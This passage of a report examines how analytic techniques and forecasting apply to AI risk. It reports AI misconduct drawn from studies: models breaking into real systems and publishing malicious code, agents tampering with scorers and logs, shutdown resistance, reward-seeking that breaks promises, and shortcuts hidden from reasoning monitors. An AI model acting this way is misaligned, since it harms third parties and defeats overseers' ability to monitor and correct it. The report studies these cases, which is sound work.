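Some of the usual corrections would make a forecast that was too low even worse. Extremizing, for example, moves forecasts away from 50%, so it would lower any that were already below 50%. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 would turn the panel's 10% for a Millennium problem by 2027 into about 4%. If that question resolves "yes", the Brier score would worsen from 0.81 to 0.93.

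The institute could instead correct for past bias by shifting the panel's AI forecasts upwards. This would be reasonable for forecasts of next year's test results, where there is a growing record, but much riskier for forecasts of AGI in 2050. If forecasters have already adjusted after so many surprises, the correction would overshoot. The climate results also show that a group can be too cautious about one technology and too hopeful about another.

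Revisions can warn of poor forecasting before outcomes are known, because a consistent forecaster shouldn't expect to revise in a particular direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models under researchers' direction, reports large revisions towards earlier dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date that AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Metaculus forecast for AGI, which uses an easier definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A few revisions in the same direction could be a reasonable response to surprising news, but a long run of them suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly.

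Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show the shift, but they seem less independent than Sarma and colleagues assume when they treat this agreement as a stronger signal. The people behind all three watch the same model releases and read each other's forecasts, so they could easily share an error in either direction.

The review describes other gaps in method. Nobody has a track record on AGI, because it has not arrived. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more for this question than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The wording of the question can matter more than either. In one survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than for machines that outperform people at every task, although the two descriptions sound alike. Forecasters may also be predicting different things,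 because an AI company could have AGI in its laboratory years before AGI changes the economy, just as American factories took two to four decades to gain much from electricity.

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts did no better than non-experts. They also cite a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction is made. The evidence for this tendency is limited, but recent expert medians fit it. In 2023 the median was 24 years away. LEAP's panel gave a median of 2050 in 2026, also 24 years away, though it used a different definition and was conditional on AGI arriving at all.

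Sarma and colleagues also found that outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential timeline models, look for coding errors in them or test how their results change under different assumptions. They recommend paying independent groups to do this work. A physicist did much of it for AI 2027 in their spare time.

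## Whether listing rival explanations improves safety evaluations

When an AI model does something alarming in a test, evaluators have to work out why. This is diagnosis, the task Heuer designed ACH for. The answer affects what the developer should do. If a model attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of an exercise, better network isolation may be enough. If it knew the company was real and hid that, the developer can no longer trust what the model writes about its own reasoning.

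Evaluators can rerun a model with one thing changed, an option intelligence analysts usually lack. Defenders of ACH can argue that listing rival explanations helps evaluators choose which experiments to run. Sceptics can reply that the experiments then decide between the explanations, and that the matrix adds only a faulty scoring rule. Nobody seems to have compared evaluators who use ACH with evaluators who don't, so whether it helps can only be inferred from cases.

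### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests where a model has to break into a target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and examined the first three in depth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

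In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, to get its fictional target to install it. The model spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

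Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Three explanations in a matrix

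At least three explanations could account for what Mythos 5 did:

- Honest mistake: it weighed the signs fairly, concluded that it was in a simulation, and acted on that conclusion.
- Biased reading: it discounted signs that the systems were real, because a simulation would let it carry on with the task.
- Concealment: it knew the systems were real and wrote otherwise.

Anthropic's researchers ran several experiments that bear on the choice. In one, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident, on its own, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, whereas the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly and the copies had not read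 that there was no internet access.

The researchers also edited what the model had just seen at points in the transcript and restarted it from there. When they added extra signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do it.

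Finally, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged this in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note.

The table gives an illustrative probability of each result under each explanation. For ACH, a probability of 10% is rated −2, 20% or 30% is rated −1, and anything higher gets no negative rating.

| Evidence | Honest mistake | Biased reading | Concealment |
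|---|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning kept calling the internet simulated | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Fresh copies judged most of the same outputs real | 30% (−1) | 70% | 70% |
| Signs of a real system changed its words but not its actions | 10% (−2) | 60% | 30% (−1) |
| An outright statement that the host was real stopped the upload | 80% | 50% | 10% (−2) |
| It acknowledged harm more often in a private note | 20% (−1) | 40% | 60% |
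| It did not try to conceal evidence of its actions | 90% | 90% | 30% (−1) |
| **ACH score** | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| **Probability, if all three start equal** | 5% | 91% | 4% |

Concealment gets only 10% for the outright statement because a model that already knew the host was real would have learned nothing from it. It gets 30% in the last row of evidence because a model can hide what it knows without deleting its traces. Other models have tried to tamper with evidence, however. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents spent days trying to trick a test's scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to alter the logs.

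Both methods favour biased reading as the explanation, and so does Anthropic, which also found the model reckless. This agreement is no evidence that either method works, because the numbers were chosen with hindsight. Anthropic is also less certain than the 91% figure suggests. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but it doubted that the model's stated belief in a simulation was entirely genuine. One of Anthropic's tools turns a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The table leaves this result out because Anthropic considers it inconclusive, given that the tool can make things up.

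The 91% is too high partly because the calculation treats the rows as independent, even though they all concern one model in one session and automated graders classified most of the answers. The result also depends heavily on the row in which the model's words changed but its actions did not. Without that row, the probability of an honest mistake rises from 5% to 24%. Heuer's sixth step calls for this kind of check, which is more informative with probabilities than with ACH scores.

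The result also depends on starting probabilities, which ACH leaves out. An evaluator who began with 10% for concealment and 45% for each of the others would end with about 1% for concealment instead of 4%. It isn't obvious that concealment should start that low. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. If Mythos 5 was hiding anything, it was probably trying to finish the exercise.

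The best argument for listing rivals comes from the first row of the matrix. In July Anthropic based its explanation on the model's written reasoning, but a model that was concealing what it knew would have written much the same thing. With that row alone, each of the three explanations has a probability of about a third, and all three ACH scores are zero. Filling in a matrix could therefore have shown Anthropic that its evidence did not support its conclusion. Finding the right conclusion still required experiments, which produced four of the six rows.

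### Explanations missing from the list

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and none of the three explanations fits. It was looking for a fictional company's chat application when it found a real company with a nearly identical name. In its reasoning, it called the site real. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation to access the system. It seems to have assumed that a real company had agreed to take part in the exercise.

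Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript in different ways and counting how often the model went on to interact with the company's site:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which it continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

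Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. After the notice on the site, most remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. An evaluator who reused the list from Mythos 5 would have found strong evidence against every explanation on it, yet ACH would still have ranked one first. Heuer's first step, having a mixed group list hypotheses, might have produced the missing explanation, but nobody has tested this for AI.

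Researchers can also find a missing explanation by looking more closely at the behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that mentioned safety tests more often as training went on. The research team first thought it was trying to work out whether it was in such a test or whether the scenario was real, but neither question seemed to matter much to the model. In a simple test environment, they found that it increasingly followed hints about what would earn a reward instead of direct instructions.

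ACH also works best when only one explanation can be true, and for AI models several often are. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic attributes the model's behavior to both biased reading and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, and suspects that momentum contributed. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier. Evaluators who use a matrix to pick one correct explanation can overlook the possibility that they need to fix all the causes.

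### Experiments that separate the explanations

Reward-seeking shows why the right experiment can be more informative than a long list of evidence. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Good results in that situation have a likelihood ratio of one, so no number of them helps an evaluator tell which kind of model it is.

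Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created situations in which the two would behave differently. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

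A model that follows its grader should break the promise more often in the first copy, and a model that follows the company's leadership should do so more often in the second. These are the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

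Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the gap in the late version. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they made honesty more prominent. In the late version, only the documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty had this effect, and the other set left the rate close to where it had been. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. The versions also sided with the grader more on coding-style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, as training continued, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

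Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on a model whose tendency was already known, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat for rewards. The documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. ACH users can seldom check their method this way, because they can't create a government with known intentions to test it on.

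An experiment can separate rival explanations less well than it appears to. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some readers saw this as self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) re-examined the same setting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

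This is good evidence that the model did not value its survival above its instructions. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity was the whole cause of the resistance, because a clear order might also overcome a mild tendency to avoid shutdown. If the clearer prompt had a 95% chance of ending the resistance when ambiguity was the whole cause, and a 50% chance when the model had such a tendency, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.9. A better test of the two explanations would be to threaten shutdown when the model has no unfinished task, because then only a model that avoids shutdown as an end in itself would have a reason to resist.

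Some readers replied that the original instructions were already fairly clear. Others thought the motive mattered less than the researchers suggested, since a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is still resisting shutdown, and almost any goal could lead it to resist. The result also doesn't hold for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, in which resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, but some models resisted even when it was explicit. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

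Experiments have limits too. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. That was correct, so the simulation can't show whether a model would also treat a real system as fake when that was convenient.

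People who can't run the model have fewer ways to tell which explanation is right. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to do more experiments. But they could not query the model mainly involved, which OpenAI had locked away (METR, 2026). METR has since called for independent researchers to investigate the motives behind such incidents, or at least to review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder. An outsider with only transcripts is in much the same position as an intelligence analyst, and probably has more to gain from writing out the alternatives than someone who can run the model.

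### What research on scheming can learn from apes

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought that a chimpanzee called Nim was combining signs into sentences. Nim did make the signs, but when Terrace studied the videotapes, he found a simpler explanation. Nim was often copying signs the teacher had just made.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns of the same danger in research on AI "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. It urges researchers on scheming to avoid these mistakes. This means comparing a striking behaviour with what the model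 does under control conditions, and taking duller explanations seriously. But researchers can also accept an innocent explanation too quickly, as Anthropic did with the withdrawn explanation for the Claude incidents.

People who worry about scheming can answer that a single case shows that something is possible. Mythos 5 published malicious code, and 15 outside systems installed it, whatever the model's motive. The case shows that models can do harm, but not how often they will or why. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This is reassuring, but in many of those transcripts the model may have had no opportunity to do anything similar.

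Some of the newer research does what Summerfield and colleagues ask. The experiment on o3 compared two matched conditions and tested a prediction that could have failed. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment and still found frequent deception and overreach when agents faced hard tasks. Both results support a narrow claim, that models will sometimes deceive people to complete a task or score well. Neither shows a model pursuing a secret long-term plan, which is what many people mean by scheming, so an evaluator should keep the two claims as separate hypotheses.

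### When the model can shape the evidence

Heuer advised analysts to ask whether an adversary might have planted their decisive evidence. Evidence about an AI model can be similarly misleading without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards reasoning for looking clean can produce reasoning that only appears so.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

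The change makes a clean record much weaker evidence. Suppose those percentages are the chance that the model's reasoning is silent when it takes a shortcut, and that its reasoning is always clean when it doesn't take one. The likelihood ratio in favour of good behaviour is then:

before the penalty: 1 / 0.112 ≈ 8.9

after the penalty: 1 / 0.364 ≈ 2.7

If the model takes a shortcut on 20% of tasks, the chance that it took one despite a clean record would be 2.7% before the penalty and 8.3% after it. An Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) matrix would probably miss this increase, because a clean record is consistent with good behaviour in both cases.

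Other training choices can have a similar effect. A team at UK AISI trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. In one run, which included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs, the written reasoning stopped matching the cheating. In the other run, the reasoning matched what the model did. Two runs are too few to establish a general rule.

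Anthropic has made a mistake like Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says the company exposed the written reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This doesn't show that Mythos 5's reasoning was distorted. But in the incident assessment, Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience with them. These methods also depend most on the model's own account.

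METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to catch many problems. But the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

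An evaluator can mark the rows of a matrix that the model could have influenced, then recalculate the probabilities without them. In the matrix for Mythos 5, these rows are the model's written reasoning, its private answers and the absence of any attempt to conceal evidence. Leaving them out lowers the probability of biased reading from 91% to 82% and raises that of concealment from 4% to 8%.

The model may also have affected the result of an experiment by suspecting that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised their setup as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. If Mythos 5 took the outright statement about the public internet for a test, it might have stopped even if it already knew that the systems were real. Raising the probability of stopping under concealment from 10% to 50%, with the other three rows still left out,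 brings the probability of concealment to 31%. Researchers could investigate this by varying the wording and position of the statement, and by checking the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs that it took the statement for a test.

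## Whether assumptions checks and premortems improve AI risk assessments

A risk assessment can go wrong because an estimate in it is too high or too low, or because it leaves out a route to harm. Scored forecasting can correct bad estimates if enough outcomes become known, but it can't correct an omission in advance, because nobody forecasts a danger that nobody has thought of. Suppose a company lists five ways its model could cause a catastrophe this year and gives each a 0.2% chance, about 1% in total. If those estimates are right but an unlisted sixth route has a 2% chance, the true risk is about three times what the company reports.

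Supporters of assumptions checks and premortems hope they will uncover routes to harm that an assessment has missed. Sceptics suspect that a company that has already decided to release a model will use them to make the decision look careful. Nobody seems to have compared AI risk assessments made with and without these techniques, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

### How people build and attack a safety case

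The most thorough assumptions checks in AI are safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an invented example about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that if someone used AI to create a new kind of attack, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

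- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of learning that it is no longer safe.

These steps add up to seven days only if each starts as soon as the previous one ends. The developer has to write that assumption down as a separate claim, which other people can challenge. A properly written safety case therefore includes a key assumptions check.

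Each of the smaller claims also needs evidence. A successful shutdown drill supports the last one if the drill resembles a real emergency. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a "defeater". A challenger might argue that executives would never switch off a profitable model, that nobody recorded the drill properly, or that the drill went well but is weak evidence of how a shutdown would go if it cost the company money. The developer must then answer the objection, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk.

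Barrett and colleagues recommend challenging a safety case in several rounds. The team that wrote it looks for its own mistakes, the company appoints challengers from outside the team, and finally independent reviewers examine the case. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the team hold a premortem, in which members consider what would probably be to blame if the case turned out to be wrong. In Klein's version, people give every reason they can think of, not only the most likely one, which is more useful for finding a route to failure that nobody has listed.

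The appointed challengers are meant to be biased. Barrett and colleagues compare them to prosecutors, whose bias offsets that of the defence. But in court both sides can usually see the evidence and neither decides the verdict, whereas an AI developer controls most of the evidence, employs the internal challengers and makes the decision.

### How small doubts add up

Someone still has to judge how serious each doubt is. Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, which collects anonymous estimates and provides feedback over repeated rounds. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies answered each question for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates was below ten percentage points.

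On 100 questions from Metaculus, the copies were better calibrated than the platform's human forecasters, mainly because they gave less extreme probabilities. Barrett and colleagues then asked the copies about objections to the cyberattack safety case. The copies gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a model down, and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around their training. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates for each objection had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points.

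That consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model share most of their mistakes, and averaging can't remove a shared mistake. The researchers also gave the most weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, although the point of a Delphi exercise is to let experts change their minds.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If a claim is true only when all n of its parts are true, and p is the confidence in each part, then:

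confidence in the whole = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, if the parts are independent

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)], however the parts are related

The seven-day claim has seven parts, counting its assumptions. Multiplying illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence by further figures for the assumptions gave a confidence of 20%, and the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero. To be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in every part. Few people could honestly be that sure that a company would withdraw its own product within a day, and the claim is only a small piece of a full safety case.

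A developer who notices an eighth assumption and writes it down also gets a lower figure than one who overlooks it, even though both arguments depend on it. This gives a company that wants a reassuring number a reason not to search too hard for assumptions. Multiplying everything together can also lead a developer to underrate backups. If either of two independent safeguards would be enough, and each works 90% of the time, the pair works 99% of the time. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues followed, advise using the figures only to compare versions of an argument and find its weak points.

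### Whether the challenge improves the decision

Most of the evidence that safety cases lead to better decisions is anecdotal. In one of the better examples that Barrett and colleagues cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review partly credited the discovery to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

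Calculating a confidence figure has less support. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that people who propose such calculations usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases. In another study, 13 of 19 practitioners interviewed about safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view.

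The worry about rationalisation is serious, and Barrett and colleagues share it. They describe building a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for an argument for it. A developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks may unintentionally choose tests that fail to bring out its skills. Each step of the argument could then look sound even though the conclusion is false.

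*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of an outside review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. Google DeepMind assumed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It argued from test results that Gemini was not capable enough.

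The reviewers found two accidents that count against the assumption about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither change needed stealth to cause harm, because ordinary checks failed to stop it. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses were less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

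Google DeepMind had also claimed that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. The reviewers found that the closest thing to evidence for this was a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that comparing an AI with skilled humans could understate the risk, because the AI might use strategies that no human would.

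Google DeepMind's inferences from the tests were more of a problem than the tests themselves. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Two reviewers tried weighing the evidence formally, asking how much more likely each result was if a claim was true than if it was false. They found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". Similarly, ACH users in the UK experiment judged individual items of evidence well but did not reach better conclusions.

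This is good evidence that an assumptions check can find an unsupported premise in a real AI risk assessment. It doesn't show that Gemini was unsafe or that Google DeepMind would have made a different decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. One of them, Bloomfield, had helped to develop the method they used. Six careful readers might have found many of the same gaps without the method.

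### An assumptions check on a 5% estimate

Adding up doubts also matters when an argument concludes that AI will be catastrophic rather than safe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written when Carlsmith was at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows how the total changes if every premise, or only one, is ten percentage points more likely, up to a maximum of 100%.

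| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points higher | Total if only this premise rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 75% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 6.4% |
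| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 50% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% |
| **All six premises** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | |

Two people who differed by ten points on every premise could think they roughly agreed, yet one would put the risk at two and a half times the other's figure. Lowering every premise by ten points gives a total risk of 1.6%. Carlsmith also tried low and high estimates for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%.

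Adding ten percentage points to a 40% premise in the table increases it by a quarter, but adding them to an 80% premise increases it by only an eighth. The total therefore depends most on how hard it is to build AI that won't seek power, and on whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, so an assumptions check could start with those two premises.

A checker should also ask what supports each number. Carlsmith based the 65% mainly on a personal forecast of AI progress, which drew on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and doesn't argue for it in the report. AI has since improved faster than many forecasters expected, so a checker might raise that figure to, say, 95%, which would bring the overall probability to 7.5%.

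Carlsmith looked for routes that the premises leave out. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these routes. The 5% estimate deliberately excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to gain too much power themselves, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

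### Whether more premises make the answer too low

Some critics think that splitting a claim into many premises makes the final probability too low. Carlsmith links this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". One reason is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If ten premises each have a 99% chance, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but someone who gives each one only 90% will put the conclusion at about 35%.

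Forecasters may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true. To judge whether a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to disempowerment, a forecaster should picture a world where safe AI has proved hard to build and companies have released dangerous systems anyway. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead may give too low a probability. If the right probability for that premise were 60% instead of 40%, Carlsmith's total would be 7.7%.

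Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can also bias the estimate, by hiding how many things have to happen. This is a good point, since a single vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, close to the original answer. But this was hardly an independent test, because Carlsmith had already worked with the six-premise version and tried to make the answers consistent. Carlsmith also doubts that the exercise removed much of the bias. A better test would give half of a group of forecasters the short version of an argument and the other half the long version, using questions whose answers will soon be known.

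The bias can favour either side of the debate about AI. More premises make any conclusion look less likely, so they make AI look safer in an argument for catastrophe and more dangerous in a safety case. An assessor can guard against this by also estimating the conclusion's probability directly and investigating any large gap between the two estimates, without assuming that either is right.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The notes announcing this give only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities changed. Raising all six by ten points would produce such an increase, but so would much larger changes to one or two of them. A list of premises is a good record of someone's reasoning only if the author updates the probabilities of the premises along with the total.

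### A biological risk estimate and a laboratory trial

Breaking a risk into steps can still be worthwhile, because researchers may be able to test a step long before they know the final outcome. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

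Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. By the median expert's figures, the risk was then up to five times the original estimate. The experts also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models from misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

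The 1.5% estimate rested on the assumption that an AI model which does well on the test would also help people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that mimic the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

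Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast: virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast: superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast: everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

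The superforecasters were closest, though the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance. Every group's median forecast for the people using AI was far too high. In the laboratory, even participants who had AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By contrast, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology could perform computer-based biology tasks at or above expert level with help from AI.

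The trial leaves open whether AI helped, because so few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6 times. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%, p = .059). Across all the tasks pooled together, AI appeared to make success about 1.4 times as likely, but that estimate is also very uncertain. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

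The forecasters reacted cautiously. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Surprisingly, the starting figure was still 0.3%, even though this survey began after o3 had matched the virologists, a result the earlier panel had thought would raise the risk to 1.5%. The people were different and the question was slightly broader, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent. But people's estimates for an imagined result may be a poor guide to what forecasters will think once it happens.

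Forecasters thus expected AI to do well on the test later than it did, and to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. Those two errors could partly cancel out in a risk estimate, so the final number could score well even though both steps were wrong. Testing the steps separately revealed both errors. People could suspect that written tests leave out hands-on skill without a formal assumptions check, but listing the assumption makes it more likely that someone will test it.

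A more detailed model shows how to use the trial's results in a risk assessment. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that could plan attacks and raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The trial found no increase close to ten points, although most of its participants were undergraduates and their tasks did not include making influenza. The estimate covers only lone attackers, so an assessor would have to add the risk from organised groups.

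### What AI companies publish

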